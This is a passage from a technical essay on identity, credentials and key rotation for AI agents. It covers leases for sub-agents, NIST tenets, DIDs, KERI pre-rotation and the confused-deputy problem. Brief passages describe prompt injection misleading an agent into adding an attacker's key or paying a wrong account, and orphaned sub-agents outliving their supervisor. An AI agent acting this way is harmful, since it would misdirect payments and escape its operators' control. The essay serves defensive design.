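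Zhang's tests found no unauthorised effects and no wrongly refused actions, out of 119 in each case, and all 33 test tasks succeeded safely. All 12 runs of a standard workflow with a real language model were also safe and completed the task. Zhang sensibly presents these results as descriptions of the tested setup, not as general rates. Even if the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 would be compatible with a failure rate of about 22%. The guarantees cover only actions that pass through the runtime, not those of an agent that reaches the operating system some other way. An administrator with database access can also alter the records.

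### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

If the invoice agent crashes while a sub-agent is reading a PDF, the sub-agent may carry on. On Linux and similar systems, a process can keep running under a new parent after the process that started it ends. An orphaned sub-agent can keep spending money on model calls and using whatever credentials it holds, with nobody reading its results. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, lists dormant credentials and identities left behind by decommissioned agents among the main risks, according to Biometric Update.

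Short-lived credentials may not solve this if they are renewed automatically. Attestation establishes that a process is the registered program on the registered machine, which is still true of an orphaned process. The platform could therefore keep renewing the orphan's certificate for as long as the process runs. Renewal also has to depend on the supervisor.

One way to do this is a lease. Suppose the supervisor must signal every minute, the platform treats it as gone after three minutes of silence, and each sub-agent's credential lasts ten minutes. In the worst case, the supervisor stops just after a signal and the sub-agent renews its credential just before the three minutes are up, so the credential stays valid for at most 13 minutes after the supervisor stopped. However, a brief network fault can also silence a healthy supervisor, and the platform would then cut off useful work. If the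 sub-agent only reads PDFs, the company can run the job again.

The company can also stop the agents' processes directly, for example by running the supervisor and its sub-agents in one container and shutting it down, but only on machines it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations share an environment and none can control the whole. If the company hires another firm's agent to read its invoices, it can't stop that agent's process. It can only stop renewing the agent's access and ask the services involved to reject credentials already issued. Zou and colleagues identify the lack of cascading revocation, where withdrawing one grant also withdraws those that depend on it, as a cause of abuse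 in delegation.

### NIST's design tenets

On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles for systems like these in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post written with Bill Fisher, Ryan Galluzzo and Tom Clancy. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes what they are for, and they fall into three broad groups:

- Accountability: Each agent has its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and an auditor can trace it to whoever launched it. A tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter shows what it did.
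- Limited access: An agent's access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- Control over decisions: What an agent may do is separate from what it decides to try, and people become involved when the stakes are high.

NIST intends organisations to combine the tenets and apply them according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. Preventing a confused deputy, for example, requires combining delegation, least privilege, a policy separate from the agent, and deterministic access decisions.

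NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. For example, SPIFFE and DPoP can make the invoice agent's access temporary, but a SPIFFE path such as /finance/invoice-agent does not identify the person who launched the agent or the payment that person wanted. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Galluzzo told a 2026 conference that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST begins this kind of work. Galluzzo also said that more of the people consulted want to extend existing standards than to replace them. NIST plans demonstrations for both companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide. The consumer case is harder because a bank has little control over an agent that a customer runs at home and may be unable to distinguish it from the customer.

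### One night's restart

At 02:00 the company stops the invoice agent for its nightly restart and raises the epoch. The old instance's certificate, issued at 01:40, is valid until 02:40. An intruder who copied the certificate and its key just before the stop can still authenticate for 40 minutes, but the payment software rejects any order with the old epoch.

A new process starts at 02:01 under the "invoices" account. It loads the agent's memory from disk but has no key or token, because the checkpoint leaves them out. The helper program inspects the process, matches it to the registered rule and supplies a certificate for /finance/invoice-agent that expires at 03:01. The instance presents the certificate to the company's authorisation server, which issues a ten-minute token for the bank's payment service and uses DPoP to tie the token to the instance's key.

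The saved state dates from 18:00 the previous evening and lists four permissions: to read the mailbox, to read purchase orders, to pay from the main account, and to pay from a reserve account. At 19:00 the finance director withdrew access to the reserve account. The company follows the Agent libOS rule for restarts too, so the new instance gets every permission except the one for the reserve account. When the model proposes to pay an overdue bill from that account, the harness refuses and refers the bill to a person.

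One payment of 4,200 euros went out at 01:59, and the old instance stopped before the bank replied. Agent libOS, like Zhao and Zhao's migration protocol, does not blindly repeat an action whose outcome is unclear, so the new instance checks with the bank and finds that the supplier has the money.

A sub-agent that the old instance started at 01:55 is still reading a PDF. Its credential expires at 02:05, and the platform does not renew it because the supervisor's lease has ended. The new instance ignores the sub-agent's late reply and starts another sub-agent to read the same file.

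At 02:09 the new instance sends its first payment order. The bank checks the token, the proof and the epoch, then logs the agent's path and the hash of this instance's key. To check the token, the bank needs the company's current signing key and a trustworthy way to find out when that key changes.

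## How a decentralised identifier is created and looked up

The bank could store the company's decentralised identifier (DID), a name that stays the same and that software can look up to find the company's current signing keys. A stored copy of a signing key would become useless as soon as the company changed the key. The company can create one DID for itself and another for its invoice agent without asking a central registry.

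The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets the standard for decentralised identifiers (DIDs). W3C (2022) compares them to mobile phone numbers, which customers once lost when they changed carrier but can now keep. Version 1.0 became an official web standard on 19 July 2022 and is still the latest finished version. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which W3C published in March 2026 as a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which it asks developers to try a standard out. Version 1.1 can't leave that stage until a companion standard on looking up DIDs has passed its own tests. The companion became a candidate only on 6 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026), and its 28 November draft is still a candidate.

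### The identifier and its document

A DID has three parts separated by colons: the letters "did", the name of a method, and a string whose form the method defines. One possible DID for the invoice agent is did:web:acme.example:agents:invoice. The method, here "web", is a set of rules for creating, looking up, changing and deactivating identifiers of that kind. Depending on the method, the records can be on a blockchain, in an ordinary database or in a file on a web server.

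The W3C standard for decentralised identifiers does not define any method for creating or looking them up. Google, Apple and Mozilla formally objected to version 1.0 partly because this means two programs can follow the standard yet be unable to read each other's identifiers. W3C overruled them, but the companion standard now has to be demonstrated with at least two openly specified methods working in at least two independent programs.

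Looking up a DID produces a DID document. This is a short one for the invoice agent, with a public key borrowed from W3C's examples:

```json
{
  "id": "did:web:acme.example:agents:invoice",
  "controller": "did:web:acme.example",
  "verificationMethod": [{
    "id": "did:web:acme.example:agents:invoice#key-1",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:web:acme.example:agents:invoice",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6MkmM42vxfqZQsv4ehtTjFFxQ4sQKS2w6WR7emozFAn5cxu"
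  }],
  "authentication": ["#key-1"],
  "assertionMethod": ["#key-1"],
  "service": [{
    "id": "did:web:acme.example:agents:invoice#mailbox",
    "type": "InvoiceMailbox",
    "serviceEndpoint": "mailto:invoices@acme.example"
  }]
}
```

The only compulsory line in a DID document is the first, the "id". It names the subject, which is whatever the DID identifies, such as a person, a company, a program or an idea. The controller is whoever can change the document. Sporny and colleagues allow a controller to be "autonomous software", so the agent could control its own DID. But it's safer for the company to control it, because a prompt injection could mislead the agent into adding an attacker's key.

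A verification method is usually a public key. The document also specifies what each key is for:

- Keys under "authentication" prove that the subject is present, for example by signing the bank's random number.
- Keys under "assertionMethod" sign statements.
- Keys under "keyAgreement" help two parties set up encryption.
- Keys under "capabilityInvocation" and "capabilityDelegation" use a permission or pass one on.

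In the example, key-1 is authorised for logging in and signing statements, but not for passing the agent's permissions to another program. If someone used it to sign such a grant, the bank should reject the grant even though the signature is mathematically valid.

The company can keep key-1 in a security chip or signing service and, for each nightly instance, use it to sign a short-lived statement naming the key that the instance generates. The document does not list these instance keys, because the company would then have to update it after every restart.

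### Looking up a DID

The program that looks up a DID is a resolver. Sabadello and Zagidulin (2026), in *Decentralized Identifier Resolution (DID Resolution) v1*, set out what it does:

1. It checks that the DID is correctly formed, that it supports the method, and that it can handle any options in the request.
2. It follows the method's own lookup procedure.
3. It returns the DID document, along with metadata such as the time of the last change. If the DID does not exist, it returns an error. If the controller has deactivated the DID, it returns no document but marks the DID as deactivated, so the bank can tell a retired agent from a mistyped name.

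One lookup option returns the document as it stood at an earlier time. If the agent signed an order in March and an auditor checks it in December, the auditor needs the March keys, which the company may have replaced since. Methods do not have to support this option.

Sabadello and Zagidulin distinguish verifiable resolution, in which the resolver can check that the document is correct, from unverifiable resolution, which offers no such guarantee. Even with a verifiable method, a bank that uses another company's resolver relies on that company to do the checks honestly and reveals to it whose documents the bank is requesting. A bank that moves money based on the result should run its own resolver.

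### Four ways to create one

With **did:key**, the company generates a key pair, adds a short code for the type of key to the front of the public key, and writes the result as text. The key in the example would become did:key:z6MkmM42vxfqZQsv4ehtTjFFxQ4sQKS2w6WR7emozFAn5cxu. The resolver works out the whole document from the identifier, so the bank fetches nothing and does not have to trust a registry or a web server. Nobody can take the identifier away, change it or retire it, so a thief who copies the private key can use the identity indefinitely. The method suits a sub-agent that reads one PDF and stops, but is a poor choice for an agent that will run for a year.

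With **did:web**, the company puts the DID document on its website. The bank's resolver turns did:web:acme.example:agents:invoice into the address of the file did.json, in the folder agents/invoice on acme.example, and downloads the file. The bank therefore has to trust the web server, the domain name system (DNS), and the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. The "controller" line in the document gives no protection, because anyone who can edit the file can change the keys. OpenVTC's project guide *did:webvh* notes that did:web has no history to expose such a change, and that whoever controls the domain controls the identity. If the company let its domain lapse, the next owner could publish a new key under the old agent's name.

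**did:plc**, which the social network Bluesky created, uses a signed log. The company writes and signs a first entry containing the agent's public keys and the keys that may authorise changes. The identifier is a shortened hash of that signed entry, which the company sends to a public directory. The bank can get the current document from the directory, or download the whole log and check it. The directory can't forge a change because it lacks the company's keys, but it can refuse to publish one or hide the latest entry. If the directory closed down, the bank would need someone else's copy of the log.

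**did:webvh** ("web with verifiable history") keeps the log on the company's own website. Curran, Jordan and colleagues, in *The did:webvh DID Method*, describe the steps:

1. The company writes the first log entry, which contains the DID document and the keys that may authorise changes. It puts a placeholder wherever the identifier will go.
2. It hashes the entry to get a 46-character string, the self-certifying identifier (SCID), and replaces each placeholder with it.
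3. It signs the entry and publishes it on the website in a file called did.jsonl. Every later entry includes a hash that links it to the one before and carries a signature from an authorised key.

The full DID contains both the SCID and the domain. The bank's resolver downloads the log, recomputes the SCID from the first entry, and checks every later link and signature. A new owner of acme.example can delete the log but can't add to it, and any log they start will have a different SCID. The company can move the DID to another domain and keep the SCID if it allowed for this when it created the DID.

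A resolver cannot tell from the log alone whether the log is complete. If the company replaced a stolen key yesterday, an attacker who controls the web server could send the bank last week's log, and every hash and signature in it would be correct. Curran and colleagues offer two optional defences. Witnesses approve each entry before the company publishes it, and watchers keep their own copies of the log, so a resolver that checks a watcher's copy can notice the missing entry.

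### Why a new DID proves very little

Anyone can create a DID, and an ordinary computer can create thousands of did:key identifiers per second. A fraudster could create one, name the program behind it "Acme invoice agent", and pass every challenge the bank sends. The bank would learn only that the program holds the key for an identifier the bank has never seen.

A verifiable credential supplies some of the missing information. It is a signed statement about a subject, which is often identified by a DID. For the invoice agent, it works like this:

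1. The company writes that the subject, the agent's DID, is a program it operates to pay suppliers, and adds an expiry date. It signs the statement with a key that its own DID document lists for making statements.
2. The agent sends the credential to the bank. It also signs a random number from the bank with key-1, which shows that it is the subject and did not merely copy the credential.
3. The bank looks up both DIDs, checks both signatures, and checks that the credential has not expired and that the company has not withdrawn it.
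4. The bank decides whether it believes this issuer on this subject.

Cryptography cannot show the bank that the issuer's DID belongs to the real company. The fraudster can create a second DID, call it "Acme", and use it to issue a cryptographically valid credential to the first DID. The bank needs some other reason to believe that the issuer is the real company.

Curran and colleagues suggest following credentials back to a known issuer. In their example, a mining company exports a shipment with a signed product passport, and the importer looks up credentials about the company. One comes from a company registrar the importer already knows. Another is a mining permit from an authority it doesn't know, so it looks up that authority's credentials and finds one from a government it recognises. The importer can choose whom to trust, but it must trust at least one issuer from the start. If it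 finds no issuer it recognises, a person has to decide.

### Self-certifying identifiers for agents

A self-certifying identifier is cryptographically bound to the keys that generated it, so anybody can verify it without relying on a third party, according to a definition quoted in *DID SCID Method Specification* (Reed, Sabadello and colleagues). *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents* (Duda, Korczynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every agent one. The draft, dated 26 June 2026, was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has not endorsed it. It expires on 28 December unless they renew it.

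They compute the identifier from the agent's public key P:

SID = Context || base32(ripemd160(sha256(P)))

The two hash functions reduce the key to 160 bits, which base32 encodes as 32 letters and digits. || means joining two strings, and Context is a short code, one character in the examples, for the type and size of key. Anyone who has P can recompute the SID. An attacker would need about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts to find another key that gives the same SID, which is far beyond any computer. In slides for an IETF meeting, Duda and colleagues call their identifiers "another form of DID".

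An SID is too short to contain the key, so a stranger needs somewhere to look it up. Duda and colleagues want a store that is widely distributed, protects its records from tampering and allows updates, and they describe two options. In DNS, the invoice agent's SID would become a name under acme.example, with a record containing the key and a description of the agent. DNSSEC, a security extension to DNS, would protect the record with signatures. The other option is IPFS, a peer-to-peer storage network that names each file by its hash. In IPFS, the agent signs a small record pointing to its current description, with a sequence number that increases at each update.

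A key alone gives the bank no reason to trust an agent, so Duda and colleagues add a meaningful name, normally taken from DNS. They don't expect individual agents to build up long-term reputations, and instead attach trust to the organisations that run them. This approach suits agents that exist for one task better than an invoice agent whose payment record goes back a year.

The formula also creates a problem for a long-lived agent. Duda and colleagues recommend supporting key changes, but a new key gives a new SID. If the store instead links the old SID to the new key, the hash no longer matches and the bank must rely entirely on the store. did:plc and did:webvh avoid this by hashing the first log entry, which stays the same when later entries change the keys.

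### The case for agent DIDs, and the objection

Saucier's *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors* argues for agent DIDs on behalf of the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry body that develops DID technology and so has an interest in its adoption. An agent that works on two platforms usually gets a separate account on each, and often nothing in the logs links the two. If someone steals the agent's key, there is no way to replace it that other organisations will recognise. Saucier does not want a new standard, because DIDs have always allowed non-human subjects. The missing parts are practical, such as systems that keep agents' keys under a policy and services that accept agents as agents instead of treating them as the users they act for.

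In Saucier's example of a procurement agent, the agent is the subject of the DID, the company is its controller, a department operates it, and the department's client may be the one who benefits. A marketplace might need to check only that the agent may ask for quotes, while the finance system requires separate approval before any payment. If the records show only that "the user authorized the app", nobody can later work out who held which role.

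This argument shows that an agent needs its own identity, but not that the identity has to be a DID. Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNSid*, proposes identifying each agent by an ordinary domain name, with no change to DNS. *DNSid* argues that DNS has worked for over 40 years, that almost every connected system can use it, and that website security and email checks already rely on it to tie names to organisations. DNS also has rules for disputes over who owns a name. Sharif (2026), in *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, would extend the kind of certificate that websites already use with fields for an agent's owner and limits. Another IETF draft applies existing login and authorisation standards to agents without defining new protocols.

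The objection is strong against did:web, which depends on the same domain and certificates and so offers a common format but no additional security. It is weaker against did:webvh. DIF lists problems that led developers to want more than did:web: a company merges or changes its name and must give up its old domain, an auditor needs to check signatures made with keys the company has since replaced, or a host shows different documents to different callers. A domain name alone solves none of these. A certificate authority can issue a certificate for the new domain, but that certificate does not show that the agent is the one that used the old domain.

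For one company and one bank, certificates are probably enough. They have a contract and can telephone each other, and the bank can record that two domains belong to the same customer. A DID with a verifiable history becomes more useful when hundreds of suppliers and banks deal with the same agent over several years, since each would otherwise have to record the link between domains separately.

### How far agents use DIDs

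There is little evidence that agents use DIDs in practice. *Delegation Without Escalation* cites an audit of 30 popular open-source agent projects, the *Grantex State of AI Agent Security 2026* report, which found that none gave each agent its own cryptographic identity and that 93% used API keys with no limits on scope. This is a second-hand report, and companies may add SPIFFE certificates or something similar when they run these projects. Still, if none of the audited projects includes a cryptographic identity for each agent, few developers are likely to be using DIDs by default.

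DIF reports three complete implementations of did:webvh 1.0, in Python, TypeScript and Rust, whose developers test them against one another. Bluesky uses did:plc for tens of millions of accounts, which shows that a log-based method can work at scale, although nearly all those accounts belong to people. However, the payments company Block abandoned its DID project, Web5, in late 2024. Neither Saucier nor Duda and colleagues report measurements of agents using their proposals, so the overhead of looking up DIDs for thousands of agents that start and stop every hour is still unknown.

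### The bank's first lookup

Suppose the company chooses did:webvh. Its signed contract with the bank includes two DIDs, its own and the invoice agent's. The bank connects those DIDs with the real company because they are in the signed contract, so a fraudster gains nothing by creating another "Acme".

The agent connects for the first time the next morning. The bank's resolver downloads both logs, recomputes both SCIDs, and compares them with those in the contract. It then checks each log entry and reads the current keys. The company's document contains the key for checking access tokens issued by its authorisation server. The agent's document contains key-1, which the bank uses to check the statement naming this instance's key. All the signatures are valid, and the bank accepts the connection.

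The bank keeps its copies of the logs for an hour so that it does not have to download them for every payment. If the bank downloaded its copy at 10:00 and the company replaced key-1 at 10:05 because someone had stolen it, the bank would keep trusting the stolen key until 11:00.

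## How keys are rotated while the identifier stays the same

When the company replaces a stolen key-1, the invoice agent's DID must stay the same, because the bank and the suppliers know the agent by it. This is impossible with did:key, because the identifier is the key itself. Any method that supports key rotation needs a record that connects a lasting identifier to its current keys. The bank must also be able to check that the real controller made the latest change to that record.

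### Records that link an identifier to its keys

The simplest record of which keys are valid is a file on a website. did:web uses one, and so does the agent:// scheme, in which the organisation that vouches for an agent publishes a list of its own keys with start and end dates. In Rodriguez's design, verifiers keep a copy of the list and download it again when a signature fails the check. This suits a routine change, because the first signature made with the new key fails against the old copy and prompts a download. It is less useful after a theft, because the thief's signatures match the old copy and a verifier won't download the new list until it receives a signature made with the new key.

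Other records differ mainly in who can authorise a change and who can get in the way of one:

| Record | Example | Who can authorise a new key | Who can hide or block the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| File on a website | did:web | Anyone who controls the website | Anyone who controls the website |
| Signed log in a central directory | did:plc | Holder of a listed rotation key | The directory |
| Signed log on a website | did:webvh | Holder of an authorised update key | The website's host, unless the bank has another copy |
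| Signed log with witnesses | KERI | Holder of the next key | Enough of the witnesses, until the controller replaces them |
| Ledger | Blockchain-based DIDs | Holder of an authorised key | Enough of the ledger's operators |

On a ledger, many computers agree on a single order of changes, so everyone can see the same history, but each change usually requires a fee.

A signed log alone does not protect against key theft. If the current key can authorise its own replacement, a thief who copies it can switch to a new key first and lock the company out.

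### Pre-rotation

KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure) prevents this by splitting control between two keys. One signs everyday messages, and the other, which stays hidden and unused, is the only one that can authorise a change of keys. Trust over IP's *KERI specification* (2026), from an industry group for digital identity standards, describes the procedure. With one key of each kind, it works like this:

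1. The company generates two key pairs, K1 and K2. It writes an inception event containing the public key K1 and a hash of the public key K2, then signs the event with K1 and publishes it. The identifier is a hash of this event.
2. The agent's signing service uses K1 every day. The company stores K2 somewhere else, and nobody outside the company has seen even its public half.
3. To rotate, the company generates K3. It writes a rotation event containing the public key K2, a hash of K3 and a hash of the previous event, and signs it with K2.
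4. The bank hashes K2 and compares the result with the hash in the inception event. If they match and the signature is valid, the bank accepts K2 as the signing key and stops accepting K1.
5. At the next rotation, the company reveals K3 and commits to K4.

Event n contains the pair (Kₙ, H(Kₙ₊₁)), where H is the hash function. The bank accepts event n+1 only if the key revealed in that event matches the hash in event n and was used to sign event n+1. The identifier never changes, because it depends only on the first event.

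What a thief can do depends on which key they have:

- The current key, K1: The thief can sign false payment orders until the company rotates and the bank finds out. The thief can't rotate, because that requires K2. The company doesn't need K1 to rotate, so it keeps control.
- An old key: After the rotation, a thief with K1 can still forge an alternative version of an event from the time when K1 was valid. But a verifier keeps the first valid version it sees and rejects later ones. The forgery can fool only a verifier who has never seen the real log and can't reach an honest copy of it.
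- The next key, K2, before the company has used it: The thief can rotate to keys of their own and commit to another. Trust over IP says this can be irreversible, because verifiers who saw the thief's event first will treat the company's own rotation as the forgery.

The protection therefore depends on storing the two keys separately. K1 has to be available all day, but K2 can stay on an offline device and be used only a few times a year. If the company stores them together, one break-in can expose both, and pre-rotation adds very little protection. Losing K2 is also serious, because nobody can then rotate the keys.

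KERI reduces both risks by letting the company commit to several next keys, each with a weight. A rotation needs signatures whose weights add up to at least 1. With three keys of weight 1/2, any two can rotate, so the company can lose one and a thief needs two. The company could add two reserve keys of weight 1/4 and leave them with an escrow service. The service couldn't rotate alone, because its keys add up to only 1/2, but it could with one of the main keys. The company can also use a next key only once, to approve a rotation, and name a different key for everyday signing.

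### Recovery keys in did:plc

did:plc ranks its keys instead of hiding the next one. According to PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025), the controller lists between one and five rotation keys in order of authority. Any of them can sign a change, but for 72 hours a higher-ranked key can undo a change that a lower-ranked one signed. The agent's everyday signing key has no power over the identifier unless the controller also puts it on this list.

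Suppose the company lists a recovery key R, which it keeps offline, above an ordinary rotation key D. At 18:00 on Friday, a thief with D publishes an operation that removes both keys and installs a new one. The company notices on Monday morning and uses R to sign an operation that points back to the last one before the thief's. The directory accepts it because the 72-hour window runs until 18:00 that day and R ranked above D in the list that the thief replaced. The thief's operation stays in the public audit history but no longer has any effect.

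If nobody at the company checks until Tuesday, the thief keeps the identifier. A thief who has R can't be outranked, and can also undo changes that the company signed with D in the previous three days. Recovery restores control of the identifier but does not reverse payments made over the weekend. Pre-rotation would have prevented the Friday takeover. With ranked keys, however, the company doesn't have to prepare a new secret for each rotation, and can still make changes with D if it loses R.

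### Pre-rotation in did:webvh

In did:webvh, update keys authorise entries in the log, and optional pre-rotation protects these keys. It does not protect key-1, which appears in the DID document and can't authorise an entry unless the company also lists it as an update key. Without pre-rotation, the update keys in force after one entry authorise the next. With pre-rotation, each entry contains hashes of possible future update keys. The next entry must list update keys that all match those hashes, and one of those keys must sign it.

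The specification by Curran and colleagues requires every entry to list its update keys, even if the company wants to keep the old ones. If an entry could inherit the old keys by leaving them out, a thief with one of those keys could get around the commitment. The company therefore needs a committed key for every entry, including one that changes only the agent's mailbox address. Curran and colleagues advise destroying each private key after use, but resolvers don't have to enforce this. Switching pre-rotation off also requires a committed key, so a thief with only an old key can't do it.

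### When a thief has both keys

KERI has one way to recover an identifier whose current and next keys have both leaked, but the company must set it up in advance by making the agent's identifier a delegated one that depends on its own. The agent's inception event names the company's identifier, and the company puts a hash of that event in its own log. The bank accepts a rotation of the agent's keys only if the company's log also contains a hash of the rotation event.

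A thief who has the agent's keys K1 and K2 can write a rotation, but can't approve it by adding its hash to the company's log. Someone who steals only the company's signing keys can't rotate the agent's keys either, because they don't have K2. If a thief does get a false rotation approved, the company can sometimes replace its approval with a later event and recover the agent's identifier. The drawback is that the company has to take part in every rotation, which seems reasonable for an agent that pays the company's bills.

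### Conflicting histories

A signed log shows that the controller approved every entry, but not that everyone received the same entries. A dishonest company could write two versions of entry 5 and show one to the bank and the other to a supplier. Both would pass every check. The company could later disown an order by producing the version that omits the key used to sign it.

KERI's main defence is its witnesses, which are servers that the controller names in the log and that sign receipts for its events. An honest witness signs only one version of each event. If there are five witnesses and the bank requires four receipts, two conflicting versions need eight receipts, so at least three witnesses must have signed both. In general, with N witnesses and a threshold of M, at least 2M − N witnesses must cheat for both versions to reach the threshold. With a threshold of two out of five, no witness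 needs to cheat, because two separate pairs of honest witnesses could each sign a different version.

did:webvh has optional witnesses too, and the controller may choose any threshold from one to all of them. The bank should therefore check the threshold as well as the receipts. It should also find out who the witnesses are, because did:webvh identifies them only by did:key, and the company could be running all five itself. In KERI, witnesses don't stop a thief who has the next key, since the thief's rotation can appoint new ones.

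Watchers also help, because a single copy of the original log is enough to expose a conflicting one. The controller signed both versions, so it can't easily blame someone else. But the comparison may come too late to stop a payment, and it happens only if someone receives both copies and compares them.

### A host that will not cooperate

The company might pay another firm to run its invoice agent and later find that the firm refuses to change the keys or give up control. KERI allows for this by letting the host hold the current signing keys while the company holds the next ones. To move to a new host, the company writes a rotation event that names the new host's signing keys and signs it with the keys it holds. The new host also signs the event, but the old host isn't involved. Because the company holds the next keys, an agent misled by a prompt injection also can't rotate the keys to take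 the identifier away from the company.

With did:plc, the company can give its own rotation key priority over the host's. The *account recovery* page for AT Protocol, the system Bluesky runs on, suggests that technically confident users consider holding such a key in case their provider goes offline. The company still depends on the directory, which can publish the wrong version of an identifier's history when two versions conflict.

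A did:webvh host can refuse to publish a new entry. DIF notes that a resolver can verify the log wherever it finds a copy, so the company could publish it elsewhere, but the bank would still have to know where to look.

### Signatures and permissions from before a rotation

Rotating keys does not invalidate the agent's earlier signatures. A did:webvh resolver recovers every earlier key as it reads the identifier's log, so an auditor can still check an order signed with an old key.

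However, a signature does not prove when someone made it. A thief who still has the March key in December can sign a new order, date it March and pass the same check. The bank can consult its own record of when the order arrived. KERI also lets the controller add a seal, which is a hash of an outside document, to the log. If the seal comes before the rotation, the document existed while the old key was valid. One seal can cover many documents, so the company could seal each day's payment orders together, and a backdated order would have no seal. Neither method separates real orders from false ones that the thief signed before the rotation, so the company and the bank would have to check those orders individually.

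Permissions that the agent granted with its old key may need to keep working after a rotation. Replacing a key breaks any grant that refers to it, but a grant that refers to an identifier can survive. KERI's delegated identifiers work this way, so the company can change its own keys without disturbing the agent's identifier.

### NostrAgent

*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a prototype identity system for agents that has this problem. It uses Nostr, a network of independent servers called relays that store and forward signed messages. Each agent publishes a declaration that includes a hash of its next public key. When the key is rotated, the old key signs a notice of its retirement, and the new key signs a declaration that names the old one. Verifiers reject a new key that does not match the hash. By default, they keep accepting the old key for an hour to give the relays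 time to receive the change.

In Larsen and Moghaddam's test, rotating an agent's key invalidated the delegations signed with the old key, and the operator had to issue them again. This happens because each grant names the receiver's key and only that key can sign the next grant in the chain. The result contradicts their claim that an operator can rotate an agent's key without losing its delegations. Ratings that agents give one another do survive. Invalidating the delegations creates extra work, but it helps after a theft because it also cancels any permissions that the thief granted with the stolen key.

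Larsen and Moghaddam listed 19 ways the system might fail and tested 17 of them, and the system passed every test. In one test, an attacker with the current key tried to take over the identity, and verifiers rejected the attempt. In another, the identity remained valid after the operator lost a key and recovered using the next one. Rotation took a median of 236 milliseconds on local test servers, a figure that excludes ordinary internet delays.

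A pass means only that the prototype behaved as its designers expected. Passes include the loss of old delegations and the fact that relays do not share messages, so agents must publish to each one separately. One of the two untested cases is a calculation of the chance that every relay loses the data. With three independent relays that are each 99% reliable, this is 0.01³, or one in a million.

The other weakness is conflicting histories, which NostrAgent can't detect. A controller, or a thief during the one-hour grace period, can send different declarations to different relays, and the design has no witnesses to expose this. Larsen and Moghaddam accept this weakness because it lets agents use ordinary relays instead of a network of witnesses. They assume that most of the operator's chosen relays are honest, and consider the design a poor fit for regulated settlement. That concern probably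 also applies to a company whose agent pays invoices through a bank.

There may be another gap, which they do not discuss. The current key signs each declaration, and a newer declaration replaces an older one from the same key. A thief with that key might therefore publish a declaration containing the hash of a next key of the thief's choosing. Only a verifier that had stored the original declaration could notice the change. In KERI, only a rotation signed with the next key can change the commitment.

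### Replacing key-1

Suppose the company uses did:webvh with pre-rotation and three witnesses, two of whom must approve each entry. A thief copies key-1 at 09:40, and the company notices at 09:55. It takes the committed update key out of a safe and signs an entry that replaces key-1 with key-2 and commits to another update key. Two witnesses approve the entry. The company publishes their approvals first and then publishes the log at 10:05. The specification requires this order so that no resolver finds an entry without its approvals.

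The thief can't reverse the change, because key-1 has no authority over the log. But the bank fetched its copy of the log at 10:00 and can use it until 11:00, which gives the thief 80 minutes in total. This one-hour period is the did:webvh default, and the company can set a different one in the log. A five-minute period would have given the thief at most 30 minutes, but would require up to twelve times as many downloads. The bank could also fetch a fresh copy before any large payment. Its resolver should remember the latest version it has seen and warn if a server later offers a shorter log.

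During those 80 minutes, the thief can sign a statement that their own program is an instance of the invoice agent. That isn't enough to make a payment, because the bank also requires an access token tied to the program's key. The company's authorisation server issues tokens only to a process with a valid certificate.

The real instance also has a problem, because the statement that names its key was signed with key-1. The company signs a new statement with key-2, but the bank's old copy of the log does not contain key-2, so the check fails. If the bank's resolver then downloads the log again, as Rodriguez proposes for agent://, it will accept the real instance and stop trusting key-1 at the same time.

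## Object capabilities and the confused deputy

Once the bank has key-2, a valid signature again shows that a payment order comes from the invoice agent. But the agent can still be a confused deputy, for example if it copies an attacker's account number from a PDF into a genuine order. Hardy explained the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

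### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The events took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. The directory also held STAT, where the compiler recorded which language features customers used, and BILL, which contained billing information. To let the compiler write to STAT, Hardy's team gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.

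Customers could also choose a file to receive debugging output. The loss happened in four steps:

1. A customer ran the compiler and gave BILL as the name of the debugging file.
2. The compiler passed that name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the licence and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing information.

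The failure is in step 3, because the customer named the file but the compiler supplied the permission. The compiler had permissions from two sources, its licence and the customer who ran it. It needed the first for statistics and the second for debugging output, but its requests contained only a file name, so it could not specify which permission to use.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some customers might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse BILL, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when written and became wrong only when the team granted the licence.

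Least privilege would not have been enough either. If the compiler had been licensed to write only to STAT, the billing file would have been safe, but a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file.

Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" to choose which of its two permissions to use for a request. This would have stopped the attack on BILL, but some programs soon needed more than two hats, and things other than files also needed protection. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

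### Passing the file instead of its name

Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and permits writing to it. The compiler would write statistics using its own permanent capability for STAT, and debugging output using a capability that the customer passed to it. A customer without a capability for BILL could not pass one to the compiler.

Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, already works this way in places. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro compare two commands that copy a file:

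```
cp invoice.pdf archive.pdf
cat < invoice.pdf > archive.pdf
```

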